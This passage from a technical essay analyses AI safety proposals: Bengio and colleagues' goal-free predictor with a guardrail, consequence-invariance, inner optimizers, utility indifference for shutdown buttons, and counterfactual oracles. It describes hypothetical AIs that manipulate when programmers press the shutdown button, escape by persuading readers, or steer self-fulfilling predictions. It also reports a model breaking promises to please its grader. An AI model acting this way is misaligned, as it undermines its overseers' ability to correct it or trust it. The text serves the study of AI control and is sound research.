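The same applies to statements of desire. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the predictor's task is to explain why someone wrote that sentence. A model that learns by imitation would have to become good at producing such sentences itself. Contextualization also lets users ask either what a source would claim about the dam or, in the form reserved for facts, whether the dam will fail.

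Few records outside mathematics and science state facts directly, so the predictor could fail to learn what the factual form means. To prevent this, a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

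The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. If P₀ is the starting distribution, or prior, and D is the dataset, the target answer to question y in context x is

P(y | x, D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D)

Suppose the prior probability that a chemical is toxic is 50%. A laboratory reports toxicity for 90% of toxic chemicals and 30% of harmless ones. If it reports that this chemical is toxic, the posterior probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If a second, independent laboratory with the same error rates also reports toxicity, the probability rises to 90%. If the second laboratory copied the first report, the probability stays at 75%. The predictor therefore has to consider where claims come from.

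The training objective J measures how far the predictor is from the posterior and reaches zero only when the two match. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2025 proposal that such a system should become safer with more computing power, because it gets closer to a single known solution. They contrasted this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as they trained with more computing power.

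Several restrictions separate training from the effects of the answers:

- The dataset stays fixed during a training run. If the predictor's answers later have visible effects, developers can record them as ordinary observations, but only for a new run.
- No part of training may reward a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. This also applies to the choice among saved versions of the predictor, which developers must make using the fixed data.
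- The predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its answer depends only on the current question and context, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many conversations.

The design also treats each released answer as an outside intervention. Users can ask the predictor what would happen if the system told the engineer 30%, but training does not favour versions of the predictor whose answers have convenient effects. This matters most for self-fulfilling predictions.

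### The guardrail

The predictor always returns a probability, and separate code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release that answer. The designers first specify a harmful event H. The predictor then estimates how likely H is if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, the scaffold withholds it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

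Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to small risks. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds only about 0.41, so the same guardrail would release the answer, although the absolute increase is a hundred times larger. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. If the dam is about to fail, withholding the answer may be more dangerous than releasing it, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

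The guardrail chooses between actions according to their consequences, which the predictor must never do. The design allows this because people write the guardrail's criterion explicitly and can audit it. The scaffold may also pass questions to an ordinary AI agent and use the predictor to check the agent's proposed actions. The complete system would then be an agent, even if the predictor had no goals.

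### Consequence-invariance

The ban on rewarding consequences is an informal rule. To state it mathematically, Bengio and colleagues consider the effect of swapping equally probable futures. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether Ann or Bob gets a job. The swap pairs each possible world where the coin lands heads and Ann is hired with the world that has the same past but where the coin lands tails and Bob is hired. Everything else that depends on the toss also differs between the two worlds.

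Such a rearrangement is called a consequence shuffle, written σ. A shuffle must pair up possible worlds one to one, leave each world's past unchanged and preserve all prior probabilities. If y is "Ann gets the job", then σy is "Bob gets the job".

A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle σ and every question y in context x for which the shuffled question is also one it can answer,

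Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In the example, Q must give Ann and Bob the same chance. A predictor that gave Ann a higher chance because it favoured her would break the condition.

The definition for training has two parts. First, the objective must give a predictor Q and its shuffled version σQ the same score, so J(Q) = J(σQ). Second, if an update turns one predictor into another with some probability, it must turn the shuffled version of the first into the shuffled version of the second with the same probability. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of training, not of every predictor along the way, because a randomly initialized network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly lack it.

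The requirement excludes rewards for particular outcomes. Suppose a predictor and its shuffled version are equally accurate, but Ann tends to get hired if the predictor's answers are released, and Bob if the shuffled version's are. An objective that scored them differently for that reason would violate J(Q) = J(σQ). Bengio and colleagues argue this informally and leave the exact relationship between the two rules to future work.

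They do prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant. The dataset D belongs to the past, so a shuffle leaves it unchanged. Shuffling "x and D" therefore gives "σx and D", and because shuffles preserve the prior, the two have the same prior probability. The same is true with y included, so

P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)
= P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D)
= P(y | x, D)

The posterior has the property because it depends only on the prior and the data, and a shuffle changes neither.

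A constant predictor is also consequence-invariant. If Q answers 1% to everything, then Q(y | x) and Q(σy | σx) are both 1%, but the engineer learns nothing about her dam. A guardrail that used Q to block actions that raise the probability of harm by more than some threshold above zero would never block anything, because Q gives the same probability whether the system acts or not. Consequence-invariance is a condition of neutrality and does not ensure accuracy, which has to come from the training target.

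The neutrality also has limits. It is relative to the prior, so if the prior already favours Ann, the predictor can favour her too. If the past settles a future event, no shuffle changes that event and the condition doesn't constrain the answer. A random-walk example in the same paper shows that some steering can satisfy the condition. Bengio and colleagues add that the condition is difficult to check from a predictor's answers alone.

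### The safety bound

Real training stops before it reaches the posterior, and an imperfect predictor could be dangerous. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of getting one. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands by their score on J, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. At every step of training,

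probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when developers initialize the network at random. C_bad is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous to begin with and training multiplies the fraction by at most 100, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

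The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its starting value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. Showing that the two factors are small is the difficult part, and the theorem doesn't do this.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to wrongly judge 100 critical messages safe for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

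This number only illustrates the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that generally underestimated the danger of emotional dependence could misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one flaw. The paper's appendix acknowledges a similar possibility, that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors vary easily without changing their score.

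The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. They could still become more common by accident if they shared some feature that training favours for other reasons. The theorem assumes that a finite limit exists, and the paper gives reasons to expect a low limit but no proof.

A further assumption is that the posterior itself is safe to use behind the guardrail. Many answers that each add a little risk could together exceed A_safe. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not by what actually happens, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover misuse, ordinary mistakes or interactions between several predictors. A simpler result in the appendix needs no assumption about C_bad. It shows that if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail and training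 converges to it, the predictor becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover any predictor that developers could obtain with limited computing power.

Nobody can currently calculate either factor. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The paper sets out requirements for contextualization but no completed algorithm, and it reports no empirical test of the design. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway, and in November 2026 Be Giant reported that the researchers were still building the system.

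### Whether "agent" is only a label

One objection is that predictors and agents differ only in how people use their outputs. Suppose developers train a system to classify chess moves by quality. On the LawZero account, this classifier has no goals. If someone connects it to a robot that always plays the highest-rated move, it becomes part of a strong chess player. The classifier is the same as before, but people now call its outputs moves.

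A predictor and an agent respond differently when people change how they use their outputs. Suppose a robot plays whichever move is rated highest, and its owner rewires it to play the lowest-rated move. A classifier that rates moves by quality gives the same ratings as before, so the robot starts to lose. A predictor's outputs depend on a standard of correctness that stays the same however people use them. An agent that wanted the robot to win, and knew about the rewiring, would reverse its ratings, because an agent chooses its outputs for what they will cause.

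This gives the distinction some content, but it doesn't make predictors harmless. The classifier and the robot together still pursue victory, just as the scaffold and the Scientist AI predictor together can form an agent. But people can see the part that turns ratings into moves, and can change it without resistance from the classifier. The *FAQ* makes a related point about predictors that play chess well. Two systems may play equally strong chess and still behave very differently elsewhere, depending on where their skill comes from.

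How developers train a system therefore matters more than what they call it. Training could range from rewarding a system for a company's share price after years of its decisions to scoring each answer separately against fixed data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader. A late version of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

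Developers who avoid such methods may need much more computing power to reach the same ability through prediction alone, and the extra training might itself make goals more likely to develop. Nobody has measured the net effect.

### An optimizer inside the network

A more serious worry is that training for prediction could produce a network with a goal of its own. An inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a goal-seeking process that arises within a trained network. It might predict accurately throughout training because accuracy keeps training from removing it, then pursue something else once people rely on its answers. No restriction on the training objective directly prevents this, because its answers during training would look the same as those of a predictor without goals.

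The goal could also be something mild, such as predicting well. A predictor with that goal might give a slightly worse answer now to make later questions easier. The FAQ argues that ordinary language-model training works against this. Training scores each predicted word separately, so a deliberately worse prediction lowers the score for that word, and the model gets no credit for making later words easier to predict. If developers instead rewarded the total number of correct predictions in a long episode, a worse prediction now could raise the total, and training could reinforce this behavior.

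The FAQ's reply to the worry about a hidden goal concerns the order in which abilities develop. If a network acquired a stray goal before it understood its training, it would act on the goal and predict badly, and training would remove the goal. The goal could survive only if it appeared after the network could hide it. In the most likely route the author can think of, many of the network's predictions share a general-purpose optimizer, and its target changes from "predict X" to "pursue Y, and predict X for now" faster than training can correct it. The author doubts that training favours such an optimizer, that its target could change so quickly, and that the network would predict equally well while doing the extra work.

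These reasons suggest the event is unlikely, but they don't prove it. They also depend on the network having little spare capacity. The FAQ illustrates this with an imaginary predictor that contains a simulated world, whose inhabitants spend years searching for each answer. Training would evaluate only the answer, so the inhabitants could have any number of goals. The more computation a network can do between a question and its answer, the less we can infer from its accuracy about how it reached the answer.

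Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would still have to act through the predictor's answers. To cause the harmful event, it would have to make the guardrail repeatedly underestimate danger, and R_shell counts such coordinated errors whatever their origin. The Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor has to assign them consistent probabilities, which gives people another way to detect an inner optimizer. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold information that never appears in the Explainer's statements.

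This reply is weaker against an inner optimizer than against ordinary error. Coordinated errors are rare in random networks because nothing coordinates them, but an inner optimizer would. Random networks almost never contain a capable optimizer, so a small R_shell is still easy to believe. However, we don't know how much more common training makes such optimizers, and the theorem simply assumes a limit, C_bad. The worry about inner optimizers therefore remains, as a doubt about that assumption.

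The paper suggests comparing predictors with similar scores to check whether the quantities that guide training, such as the size of the gradients, also identify predictors that behave dangerously in some simplified test. If they do, training could be favouring dangerous predictors by accident, and C_bad might be large.

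## Whether a goal-free predictor is the limiting case of indifference

The argument that a goal-free predictor is just an agent made indifferent to everything has three premises:

1. Utility indifference removes an agent's stake in one event without changing its other goals.
2. The agent's makers can repeat the correction for any number of events.
3. An agent that is indifferent to every event has no goals.

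If the argument works, the theorems about indifference also apply to predictors, and predictors may fail in the same ways. The main papers on indifference don't take this limit. The derivation below applies their formulas to it and is not a published result.

The premise about a single event matches Armstrong's original aim, with one qualification. The corrected agent keeps its goals but pursues them as if the event won't happen. This makes little difference if the event is unlikely, but a large difference if the "event" covers almost everything that could happen.

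### Repeating the correction

Researchers have already extended indifference beyond one event. A note on the Alignment Forum, *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents*, describes several agents that are indifferent to changes in their own reward functions and in each other's, with possibly a different change at every time step. In the 2015 paper on value selection, Armstrong treats a single agent whose utility function changes again and again. At each time t, this agent takes the action a that maximizes

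E[u_t | a, the change from u_t to the next utility function fails]

An agent can be indifferent to many events and still be single-minded. The agent here is indifferent to every change in the sequence, but at any moment it has one goal, u_t, and pursues it as if it would keep that goal forever. Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in u_t.

These constructions cover changes of goal. Making an agent indifferent to other events as well is harder, because one correction can undo another. Suppose an agent is already indifferent to whether its button is pressed. Its makers also want it to be indifferent to an alarm, so they add 10 units of utility to every world in which the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds in 80% of the worlds where the button is pressed and 20% of the worlds where it isn't, the new correction adds an average of 8 units with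 a press and 2 without, so the agent now prefers a press by 6 units. The makers can avoid this by working out all the corrections together and comparing every outcome with the same reference event.

The last premise is false as it stands. The conditions for being indifferent to an event X and for having no goals are different:

- Indifference to X: E[U | X; a] = E[U | not X; a] for every action a
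- No goals: E[U; a] = E[U; b] for every pair of actions a and b

An agent is indifferent to an event if, after a given action, it expects the same utility whether or not the event happens. It can still prefer one action to another. Suppose an agent gets 6 units of utility for opening a valve and 3 for leaving it closed, whatever happens afterwards. It is indifferent to every later event, but it always opens the valve. Indifference to every event would remove this preference only if the agent's own actions counted as events. The limiting case could therefore mean either indifference to everything that happens after the agent acts, or indifference to its own actions as well.

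### Compensating every outcome but one

Suppose the makers choose a reference event R and compensate the agent for every outcome outside it. For each action a, they add the same amount to all those outcomes:

f(a) = E[U_N | R; a] − E[U_N | not R; a]

This is Soares and colleagues' formula, with "no press" replaced by R and U_N as the utility function on both sides. The proof of their Theorem 4 doesn't depend on what the event is, so it applies here too. The agent takes the action with the highest E[U_N | R; a], as long as the probability of R is strictly between 0 and 1 under every action.

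Compensating the agent for more outcomes means making R smaller. When only one outcome r is left, the average over R is the utility of r itself:

expected utility of a = U_N(a, r)

The agent hasn't lost its goals. It still ranks its actions by U_N, but as if r were certain.

A new version of the umbrella problem shows the effect. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in the rain and 3 in dry weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 6 in dry weather. The chance of rain is 90%. For the original agent, taking the umbrella is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 and leaving it is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so it takes the umbrella.

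Now suppose the makers compensate the agent for rain, with dry weather as the reference. They lower the value of carrying an umbrella in the rain by 2 units, from 5 to 3, and raise the value of being in the rain without one by 6 units, from 0 to 6. Taking the umbrella is now worth 3 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 6, so the agent leaves it at home and gets wet nine times out of ten. The agent knows that rain is likely, but the rain no longer affects its decision. By its original standard, it loses 4.2 units on average.

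| System | 90% chance of rain | 10% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Takes the umbrella (4.8 against 0.6) | Leaves it (3.2 against 5.4) |
| Agent with "dry" as the reference | Leaves it (3 against 6) | Leaves it (3 against 6) |
| Agent with "rain" as the reference | Takes it (5 against 0) | Takes it (5 against 0) |
| Predictor | Reports 0.9 | Reports 0.1 |

The two corrected agents act the same way whatever the chance of rain, because the correction makes that probability cancel out. This is useful for a shutdown button, since the agent has no reason to change the probability of a press. But a predictor's whole task is to report such probabilities, so extending indifference to more outcomes makes an agent less like a predictor.

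The same thing happens if the agent's only action is to report a probability. Suppose an agent reports a probability q of rain and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. With a 90% chance of rain, its expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.9, so it reports the true probability. Now suppose its makers make it indifferent to the weather by compensating it for rain, with dry weather as the reference. Its expected penalty becomes q², so it reports 0 whatever the chance of rain. With rain as the reference, it always reports 1.

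The limit partly resembles a system that is goal-free in the looser sense used in the *FAQ*. If the makers compensate each outcome separately, every outcome of action a has the same value, U_N(a, r). The utility function then depends only on what the agent does, as in a goal-agnostic system. However, the corrected agent's values come from U_N and the makers' choice of r, so nothing ensures that it favours accurate answers. If the agent controls machinery instead of answering questions, a fixed preference for certain actions could also do harm, even if the agent doesn't care about the result.

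A small reference event is also hard to use. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, r is one exact history that almost certainly won't happen, and the agent has to judge every action by how well it would do in that history. An action that rules out r has no defined value, because the formula divides by the probability of r. The makers would have to pick r, and each choice could produce a different agent.

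### When every action ties

The makers could also give every action the same utility. The agent would then have a constant utility function, and so no goals in the strictest sense, but nothing would determine what it did.

Armstrong makes a related point about agents that learn their values from people. Starting with no values might avoid conflicts between old values and new ones, but "a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything", including to learn. This doesn't rule out a goal-free predictor, even though a predictor has to learn a great deal, because a system can learn without a motive. For example, an algorithm can fit a line to data by adjusting the slope, with no motive to improve the fit. Armstrong's point applies to agents that act only when they have a reason to, and taking away such an agent's reasons doesn't turn it into a predictor.

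Weakening the original agent's goals also doesn't gradually turn it into a predictor. Suppose the makers multiply all its utilities by 0.001. Taking the umbrella is now worth 0.0048 and leaving it is worth 0.0006, so the agent still takes it. Multiplying by a millionth wouldn't change its choice either. The two actions tie only when the multiplier is exactly zero, and then the agent might do either. It never starts reporting the chance of rain as the multiplier shrinks.

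An agent with a constant utility function could behave like a predictor if it had a rule for breaking ties, such as "give the posterior probability". The rule alone would then determine its answers. A goal-free predictor therefore needs such a rule as well as indifference to outcomes. Bengio and colleagues require both the posterior as a target and a ban on rewarding consequences, because they think a good target alone might not prevent hidden goals in practice.

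We can call the rule itself a goal, but only in the sense that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because we can always define one that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Even a rock has a utility function in this sense, so knowing that a system has one helps little in predicting its behaviour. Whether a predictor has a reason to resist shutdown depends on which answers its utility function covers. A system that gets 1 unit for a correct answer to the present question, and nothing for anything else, loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. A system that gets 1 unit for each of the next thousand correct answers would lose up to 999 units if someone switched it off after the first, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown even though its utility depends only on accuracy.

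### An oracle that scores only on unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an intermediate case. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. The paper makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that its oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would choose such an answer.

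One remedy is to switch the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads it. The oracle then gains nothing by manipulating its readers. But Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design "totally useless", because the oracle ranks all its answers equally and so gains nothing by answering well either.

The counterfactual oracle solves this by checking a few answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

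1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure, E, is small.
3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0. Only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

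The reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Its expected value is

−(variance of F) − (E[F] − o)²

The oracle can change only the second term. Because only erased answers earn a score, this term is highest when o = E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle's answer can't change this expected value, because nobody sees an erased answer. Persuading people to release the oracle wouldn't raise its reward, because people read answers only when the reward is fixed at 0.

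The mechanism is a form of utility indifference. Because its reward is always 0 when people read its answer, the oracle acts as if nobody will ever read it. This is the effective disbelief that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe in their paper on indifference.

Erasure therefore serves as the reference event, as dry weather did for the walker. It is a much better choice because it fixes only whether anyone reads the answer, and everything else keeps its usual probability. The device doesn't affect the weather, so if F is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the oracle's best answer is still 0.9. Unlike the forecaster that was compensated for rain, which ignored what it was supposed to predict, the counterfactual oracle ignores only the effects of its own answer.

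The oracle still has a goal, which is to score well when the device erases its answer. This causes no trouble as long as the oracle can't influence the automatic checker or the erasure device. If it could influence the device, the design would have a problem much like the shutdown problem. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer earns 0 or less and an answer that people read earns 0, so the oracle would prefer people to read its answers. A rule with only positive scores would make it prefer erasure. The design avoids both motives by making the erasure random and out of the oracle's control.

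The method also depends on what people do after the device erases an answer. They might put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could predict this, and its answer would then reflect the effects of the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the same question again. They also point out that the answers people read are only as good as the checks people make after erasures. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure.

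The design makes public predictions less accurate, as a small experiment shows. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased and nobody saw it, the company made a fixed profit of between 0 and 25. If the prediction became public, it influenced investors and customers, and the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For a company that would have made 6, it predicted 6, but publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8.

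A prediction that accounted for its own effect would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Bengio and colleagues would let the code around their predictor search for such self-consistent answers and, if there are several, choose between them by explicit criteria. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy so that it never has to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. This can be an advantage when people ask it which risks they face, since they want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

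Other designs keep the counterfactual question but change how the system answers it. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasure happens only in the planning world, the model the oracle uses to work out its answer, so nobody has to erase real answers. A sequence predictor can also answer the question without maximizing a reward. Suppose it receives a special message whenever a device erases its answer. To find out what would happen if nobody read the answer, people add that message to the record and ask for the most likely next observation. The added message specifies the counterfactual, so the design doesn't need a reward to make the system ignore its readers.

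How much safety a counterfactual oracle provides depends on what it does internally. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would be blind to all the consequences of its predictions, including outcomes that a prediction is evidence for but doesn't cause. An oracle without this blindness might notice that its prediction is evidence about what similar systems are predicting, and choose a prediction that indicates a better outcome. A counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is blind in this way. The blindness may fail if the model represents the counterfactual in an unexpected way, or if several oracles interact. According to the post, full blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to train for it.

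Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic. They take inspiration from earlier work on disconnecting an oracle from the effects of its answers. That work was meant to contain a finished superintelligence that might already have goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

### A condition on utility and a condition on answers

Indifference is a condition on a utility function, whereas consequence-invariance applies only to a predictor's answers, which must stay the same when equally probable futures are swapped. Developers can therefore require consequence-invariance of a system that has no utility function. Armstrong's correction needs access to a utility function, and an ordinary neural network doesn't contain one that its developers could find and edit.

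The two conditions also differ in whether probability matters. An agent can be indifferent between rain and dry weather whatever the chance of rain, but consequence-invariance applies only to futures with equal prior probability. If rain has a 90% chance, a permitted swap can't exchange all the rainy futures for dry ones. Without this restriction, a neutral predictor would have to give rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, so it couldn't be accurate.

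Utility indifference also takes one outcome as the standard and adjusts the others to match, so the agent acts as if that outcome were certain. Consequence-invariance has no such standard. In the example of the coin toss that decides whether Ann or Bob gets a job, the predictor must treat the two futures alike, but it doesn't have to assume that either will happen.

A model in the paper by Bengio and colleagues shows what this symmetry prevents. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor gives the probability of a step to the right, and any answer between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes correct once people release it. An accurate predictor could therefore steer the counter by choosing among these answers. But exchanging left and right produces an equally probable future, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to give mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions.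 If it answers 0.7 at position −3, it must answer 0.3 at position 3. To steer the counter towards position 5, it would have to push right from both positions, which the condition doesn't allow.

A consequence-invariant predictor could still steer the counter towards 0, since pushing right from −3 and left from 3 is symmetrical. In a variant of the model, the positions form a circle and the starting point is random, so no position is special and the predictor can't steer towards any of them.

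With utility indifference, the makers would have to name the targets they were worried about. They could compensate an agent for reaching position 5, but if the agent also valued position 6, it could still steer there. Consequence-invariance doesn't require this and can exclude goals that nobody thought of, but only where the future has a suitable symmetry that the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this condition a critical caveat and don't analyse how often it holds.

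## Whether each system manipulates events correlated with the button

An agent with utility indifference will not sacrifice anything to make a button press more or less likely. It can still gain by controlling the circumstances in which people press the button, because it judges each plan by the outcomes it expects if nobody presses it. If a plan ensures that people press the button whenever things go badly, only good outcomes remain in that calculation. A goal-free predictor gains nothing from such a plan, but its answers can still affect the same events because people act on them.

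### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. The normal utility U_N gives the agent 10 units if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent chooses the action with the higher expected U_N in worlds without a press. If it watches, the coin has nothing to do with the button, so this value is

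0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent therefore builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the only difference is that the agent now shuts down when it does. The compensation term makes this look like a gain. If shutting down is worth 2 units under U_S, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, so a shutdown after tails counts as 2 + 8 = 10, whereas tails without the arm would have been worth 0.

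The agent can gain in this way without changing the probability of a press. Suppose the programmers would have pressed the button half the time, whatever the coin showed. If the agent keeps them away from the button and builds the arm, the probability of a press is still one half, but the value of the plan rises from 5 to 10. Theorem 4 allows this because it shows only that the agent won't accept a lower expected U_N, given no press, to change that probability, and the arm raises this expected value.

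The arm doesn't have to be perfect. If it works 99% of the time, the button stays unpressed whenever the coin lands heads (probability 0.5) and in 1% of the cases where it lands tails (probability 0.005 overall). The chance of heads given no press is then 0.5 / 0.505, or about 99%, so building the arm is worth about 9.9. The agent would give up almost 4.9 units to build it. Even an arm that works half the time raises the value from 5 to about 6.7.

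### Gambles, provocation and good news

Soares and colleagues point out that the outcome the agent hopes for can be arbitrarily unlikely, so the agent may take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown in all but the best cases. Suppose it can have 5 units for certain or enter a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 units. The lottery alone is worth 0.01 units, but if an arm always presses the button after a loss, the agent values the lottery at 10. It therefore enters the lottery, and 999 times out of 1,000 it wins nothing and is shut down.

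The agent gains from such gambles only if the arm is very reliable. If the arm works 99% of the time, the lottery is worth about 0.9 units, because in most worlds where the button isn't pressed, the agent has lost and the arm has failed. The lottery is worth more than the certain 5 units only if the arm fails in fewer than about one in a thousand losses.

An indifferent agent wants its button pressed only after bad news. If it cannot reach the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers respond by shutting it down. An agent whose shutdown payoff is too high might also provoke its programmers, but it would do so whatever its luck.

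The agent also has a motive to stop presses that follow good news. Suppose an arm presses the button when the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only after tails, so leaving the arm in place is worth 0 to the agent and removing it is worth 5. The same motive arises if programmers press the button after 80% of heads and never after tails. The chance of heads given no press is then 0.1 / 0.6, so the agent's prospects are worth about 1.7, and it would give up as much as 3.3 units to stop the programmers reacting this way.

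Soares and colleagues think this could be disastrous in more complex settings, because the agent would have an incentive to change the programmers themselves. Whether news is good depends on U_N, which the programmers don't trust. If U_N rewards something harmful, the agent's successes should make the programmers press the button.

The phrase "managing the news" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 to criticize evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the action that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Soares and colleagues see a resemblance in the indifferent agent, which treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. The agent reasons conditionally, estimating how the coin probably landed given that the button was not pressed. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning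 might fix this.

### The asteroid and a rule with fixed weights

Arbital's article on utility indifference describes a similar failure in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. The example concerns a different rule, which has no compensation term. Before any press, the agent gives the two branches fixed weights, whatever the real probability of a press:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

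The agent cannot change the weights, so it is supposed to have no reason to change the probability. Suppose the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. In worlds where it doesn't press the button, the asteroid now always misses.

Suppose U_N is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, and U_S is 50 either way. Without the commitment, the plan is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 50 = 13.25. With it, the plan is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 87.5. The asteroid is as likely to hit as before, but the agent acts as if it had reduced the chance from 99% to 25%. Similarly, if it committed itself to pressing the button when a lottery ticket lost, it would act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. Under the compensation rule, the agent acts as if no press will come, so the same commitment would make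 it act as if a hit were impossible.

Arbital distinguishes this from the behaviour of an agent that wants its button pressed because the impact matters less under U_S than under U_N. In the calculation above, U_S has the same value with and without the commitment. The agent gains only by moving the bad outcome into the branch where U_N doesn't count.

A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference*, an Alignment Forum post, compares this to gerrymandering, in which politicians move voters between districts to win more seats. The commenter imagines an AI that should make paperclips if its button is unpressed and staples if it is pressed, with each goal weighted one half. The AI first receives 1 to 10 units of resources, with each amount equally likely, and can then influence the button. If each unit makes one item, the AI makes 5.5 items on average whatever it does with the button.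 But if it arranges a press only when it has 10 units, its plan scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, because the luckiest tenth of cases now gets half the weight.

### Compensation by full history

In Armstrong's 2010 version, the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to the event, which removes the gain from the arm. The following calculation, which is not from either paper, shows this by applying his formula to the 99% arm.

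Let s be the value of shutting down under U_S. The result of the toss is part of the history, so heads and tails need separate calculations:

- After heads, the arm doesn't move and the agent gets 10.
- After tails, the arm presses the button 99% of the time. The correction subtracts the average value with a press, which is s, and adds the average value without one, which is 0 because the coin has landed tails. A press is therefore worth s − s + 0 = 0. If the arm fails, the agent also gets 0.

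The two actions are worth

- Build the arm: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0) = 5
- Watch the coin: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The agent gains nothing from the arm, and if building it takes any effort, the agent prefers to watch. The calculation requires the 1% failure rate. If the arm were perfect, there would be no world where the coin lands tails and the button isn't pressed, so the zero-probability problem would return because there would be nothing to compare with.

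The 2015 formula gives a different result because it puts heads and tails in the same group. It compares a press after tails with the average world without a press, where the coin has almost always landed heads. Armstrong allows histories to be grouped this way only if the event has the same probability after each of them. The arm violates this condition because the probability of a press is 0 after heads and 99% after tails.

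The same method removes the other motives:

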